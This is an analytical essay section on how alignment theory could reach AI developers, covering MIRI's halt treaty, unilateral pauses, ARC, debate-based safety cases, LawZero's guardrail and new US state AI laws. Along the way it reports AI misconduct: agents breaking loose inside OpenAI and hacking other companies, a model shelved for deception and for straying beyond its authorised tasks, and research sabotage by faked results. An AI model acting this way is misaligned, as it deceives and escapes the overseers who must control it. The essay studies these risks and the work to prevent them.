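In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a sample treaty to show that a halt was feasible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep today's safe applications. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4 (2023). Inspectors would track AI chips to enforce the limit.

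A fixed limit on training computation gets weaker as algorithms improve. If developers halved the computation needed for a given result every year, then after five years a run at the limit would match one of 3.2 × 10^25 operations today, which is more than GPT-4 took. This is presumably why the MIRI Technical Governance Team also wants to restrict certain AI research. But if Yudkowsky was right that most of the work on a Friendly AI is work on building the AI, theorists' research may look to an inspector like research towards superintelligence. A treaty strict enough to last might therefore forbid some of the alignment research it was meant to make time for.

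A halt would remove the need to guess which project will finish first, because no project could finish while it holds. Time spent on safety would also no longer put a project at a disadvantage, so the favourite in the five-project example could spend its twelve extra months on safety without the runner-up overtaking it.

The value of this depends on how long the halt lasts. Suppose the theory needs another 20 years. An agreement with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year would last that long 82 per cent of the time. At 3 per cent a year the figure is 54 per cent, and at 10 per cent it is 12 per cent.

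An official or committee would eventually have to decide that it was safe to start again, and would become the theory's first audience. An authority that can refuse permission could make every developer use the theory, which no theorist has ever been able to do. It would also have to recognise a sound theory, and Bourgon expected regulators to find this difficult. He mentioned Soares's alternative of giving up on designing AI from scratch and instead copying human brains onto computers or enhancing human intelligence. Officials could tell more easily whether that had worked. Soares and Yudkowsky wanted people with enhanced intelligence to solve alignment, because they thought humanity should not attempt it at its present level of ability.

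A reader of the 2024 announcement objected that even the nicest person, made superintelligent and left running for millions of subjective years, might destroy everyone by accident. Others replied that such a mind would still be safer than a trained network and better than we are at avoiding mistakes. If Soares is right, the existing mathematics would at most be a starting point for those successors, and today's AI companies might never use it.

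MIRI has also given up on finding one good recipient for its theory. MIRI (2025) considered a world that bans all frontier AI development except one project under tight international control. This would mostly solve the old problem of getting theory to the right project, because everyone would know years in advance which project was critical, and it would have no rivals to race. MIRI still thought that "by far the likeliest outcome" was that everyone dies. Its governance team compared four scenarios for the world's response to AI and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

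By 2026 MIRI was mainly campaigning. Its *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service, and mentioned an opinion article in *The Hill* that urged the US government to lead a global halt. In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign that it planned to show in cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), rcc welcomed the campaign but complained that the video doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it threatens anyone. MIRI writes on its website that its earlier efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that AI development should stop until somebody solves alignment.

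### Would the companies stop?

Some people at the leading companies have moved towards MIRI's position. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". On 9 September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Within days, chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). MIRI reports that more than a thousand employees also called for a possible slowdown.

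*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. In 2013, Yudkowsky did not expect a series of gradually larger disasters, but something like one seems to have begun.

A company may want a slowdown but be unwilling to slow down first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a mathematical model of this problem in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). In the model, two firms are racing towards disaster, and each has some degree of trust that the other is rational. With low trust, they always race until the disaster happens. With intermediate trust, they may either stop at once or race until the disaster, and both outcomes are stable. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever falls with the square of the odds each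 assigns to the other being rational, so odds ten times better make an endless race roughly a hundred times less likely. Clark concluded that to slow down, companies would need to share information about their work and have tools to verify it.

This need not conflict with the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which ignorance is safest, because the two models concern different information. Armstrong's teams take more risks when they learn who is ahead, whereas Clark's firms need reassurance that a rival will stop if they do. A verification scheme that revealed compliance but not capabilities might address both problems, although it would be hard to design.

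Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, thinks one company could start a pause alone. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that it stop its frontier training runs, define the pause in whatever way suits its teams, and invite others to join. If they don't, it resumes. Staff would move to alignment and products in the meantime, so the pause would put some of the world's most skilled engineers on safety work. Irving admits that a conditional promise is hard for a company to make. It would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was influencing its rivals, and companies do not usually act on such evidence.

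In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median date for superintelligence, without a slowdown, at perhaps early 2028, and recommends pressing the companies to pause within six to twelve months. He wants outside technical researchers to prioritise measuring AI progress and establishing evidence of risk. He also wants some people to keep working on alignment, but a mathematical programme that needs a decade fits his plan only if the pause comes first.

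### Adding theory to trained networks

Several groups still do theory, and most of them have dropped MIRI's requirement that the developer build its system on the theory from the beginning. One example is John Wentworth, an independent researcher, who argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that disaster is most likely to come from companies asking early AIs to solve alignment for them. Even without plotting anything, the AIs would produce "slop", work that looks right but is wrong, and the companies would be unable to tell the difference.

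Wentworth studies whether different minds, human or artificial, tend to arrive at the same concepts. If they do, researchers might be able to recognise human concepts inside a trained network. His essay *Just Retarget the Search* (2022) describes how they could then find the part of the network that represents its aim and replace it with a better aim. The company that trained the network could add this step at the end without changing its training process, and it would have a commercial reason to do so because customers want models that aim at the right thing. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could find such an easy, late addition. The method works only if the network has an identifiable aim to replace, which nobody has established for the leading models.

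The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, wants to predict how a network will behave by analysing its weights. In *ARC progress update* (2025), Eric Neyman described the goal as doing better than random sampling, in which a tester runs the network on many inputs and counts what happens. Sampling is poor at finding rare failures, since a tester needs about three billion runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a billion runs. If ARC could estimate the probability of such a failure from the weights, a developer could train the network to reduce it.

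ARC treats limiting the computation needed for safety as part of the mathematical problem, since its method has to match sampling without using more computation. A company could then adopt the method for the same reason it runs tests, to avoid releasing a product that fails disastrously. But ARC's results in 2025 were for networks far simpler than a commercial language model. Christiano has since warned on a podcast about how quickly AI is advancing, according to Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, who thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year.

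In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million that gives grants for outside research in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and learning theory. Anthropic was among its partners, and OpenAI later contributed $7.5 million. The companies most likely to use the research are therefore helping to pay for it, which gives them a reason to read it but doesn't commit them to using it.

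The institute's researchers have also described how a theoretical result could become part of a company's decision. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Marie Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, consider an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The company trains the AI through debate, in which AIs point out flaws in each other's answers and a judge rewards the winner. The argument that the AI is safe to use has four parts:

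1. The AI has become good at the debate game.
2. An AI that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest while the company is using it.
4. The company is using it for work that can tolerate some errors.

Theory is needed mainly for the second part, to show that the rules of the debate favour honesty even when the debaters know more than the judge. The company would do extra training before it used the AI and would keep training it afterwards. It would have an unusually strong motive to do this, because a company that relies on AI for its own research would be the first harmed if that research were false. Every company that automates its research would have the same motive, so the institute does not have to guess which one will lead.

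### New foundations

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician formerly associated with MIRI, has stayed closer to the original programme. Kosoy wants a theory of learning agents strong enough to prove guarantees about them. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Kosoy and Alexander Appel studied agents whose models of the world are incomplete. An ordinary model assigns one set of probabilities to what will happen after each decision. Theirs allows a range of such sets, and an adversary can choose the worst one. They proved limits on the agent's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best available policy would have done.

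Guarantees like these hold for the learning algorithms in the proofs. A company that trains language models would have to switch to such an algorithm or show that its own satisfies the same assumptions. Either would probably be expensive, and the company has no obvious commercial reason to do it while its existing method is winning customers. Kosoy's programme therefore seems to depend on someone stopping the race, or on the theory eventually producing AI that is better as well as safer, so that careless developers would want it too.

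A newer organisation, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), hopes that governments will supply the motive. RESI includes researchers from cryptography and wants to make AI "safe by design". It plans to define safety properties exactly, prove which ones are possible, and build mechanisms whose guarantees still hold when they are combined into larger systems. Like Yudkowsky, its researchers argue that testing can find failures but cannot rule out important kinds of failure. They also write that technical success will require influencing policy, regulation and enforcement.

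Cryptography is an encouraging precedent. Engineers built its methods into standard software, and most websites now use them without anyone at the company having to understand the proofs. Programmers can easily add encryption to almost any system, and its designers can say exactly what an attacker must not learn, but RESI still has to find a component like that for AI and describe just as exactly what it should prevent.

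Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is trying to build a system himself. He founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The design resembles the tool that Karnofsky wanted in 2012, but the AI is also supposed to remain uncertain between rival explanations.

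LawZero's work could matter even if another company builds the first critical AI, because that company could use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for its own agent. Before the agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and would block the action if the estimate was too high. The company would have to pay to run a second model and would lose some useful work to false alarms. If the guardrail wrongly blocks one harmless action in a hundred, an agent finishes a 200-step task without interruption only 13 per cent of the time. With one false alarm in ten thousand, it does so 98 per cent of the time. Customers would hardly tolerate the less accurate guardrail, but a company would have good reason to accept the more accurate one, which would protect it from lawsuits and embarrassing accidents.

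The guardrail also has to understand the consequences of an action about as well as the agent does. Otherwise the agent could do harm that the guardrail fails to foresee. LawZero or its partners would thus need models that understand consequences about as well as frontier models do, even if they can't act as well, and $30 million is very little for that. Legg's old objection to the Singularity Institute applies here in a weaker form, because LawZero doesn't have to finish first but can't be far behind.

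### What companies have accepted so far

Most of these plans require a company to give something up for safety, and OpenAI recently did. Reuters reported that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

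The delay lasted between a few weeks and a month and a half, since OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, according to Zvi. The new model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one capabilities index and was three points behind it on another. With rivals this close, a company that wants to stay in front cannot spend much longer than OpenAI did on safety alone. MIRI had expected multi-year delays for most designs. The episode is good evidence that a leading company will give up a finished model after a bad test result, but hardly any evidence that it would accept a year's delay for the sake of a theory.

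OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Hiscott and Hendrycks describe concerns that monitoring it for misaligned behaviour had become harder. If the concerns are right, OpenAI chose to give up, at least temporarily, some of the visibility that Amodei had called the linchpin of the debate in 2013, rather than hold the model back.

Jurkovic wants companies to be more willing to devote computing power to safety and to support features such as reasoning that people can read. This would also help theorists, because a company that already reserves a tenth of its computers for safety can try a new method that needs a lot of computing power without debating again whether safety is worth the resources.

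### What the law requires

Governments can impose the same burden on every company, and American states have begun to do so on a small scale. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe the new state laws. The White House has a separate voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported the accord's deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

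| Measure | What developers must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; applies to large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Law in force from the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
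| White House accord (voluntary) | Form an internal safety team and hire outside auditors | By 31 December 2026 |

These measures require tests and procedures, not a theory of agents. A developer can comply by writing down its precautions, reporting incidents and giving auditors access, without knowing what goals its AI has. The penalties are also small compared with the cost of redesigning a system. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company the law covers.

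Theory could still enter through these rules. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that wrote a theoretical guarantee into its framework would be legally bound to it. But the company decides what goes into the framework, and it has little reason to promise something its engineers don't know how to deliver. Under the White House accord, minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could eventually require an argument like the one Buhl and colleagues sketch, in which a company explains why its AI would not sabotage the company's work.

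An auditor would then have to check the argument. An auditor can fairly easily check whether a company ran a test and acted on the result. But to check a guarantee from Kosoy's or MIRI's kind of theory, the auditor would have to know whether the trained network satisfies the proof's assumptions, and Demski objected that the developers do not know this themselves. ARC's method would suit an auditor better, because it is meant to produce a number from the network's weights. Until someone has a method like that for a full-sized model, regulators can require companies to look for dangerous behaviour, but they have no theoretical standard to enforce.
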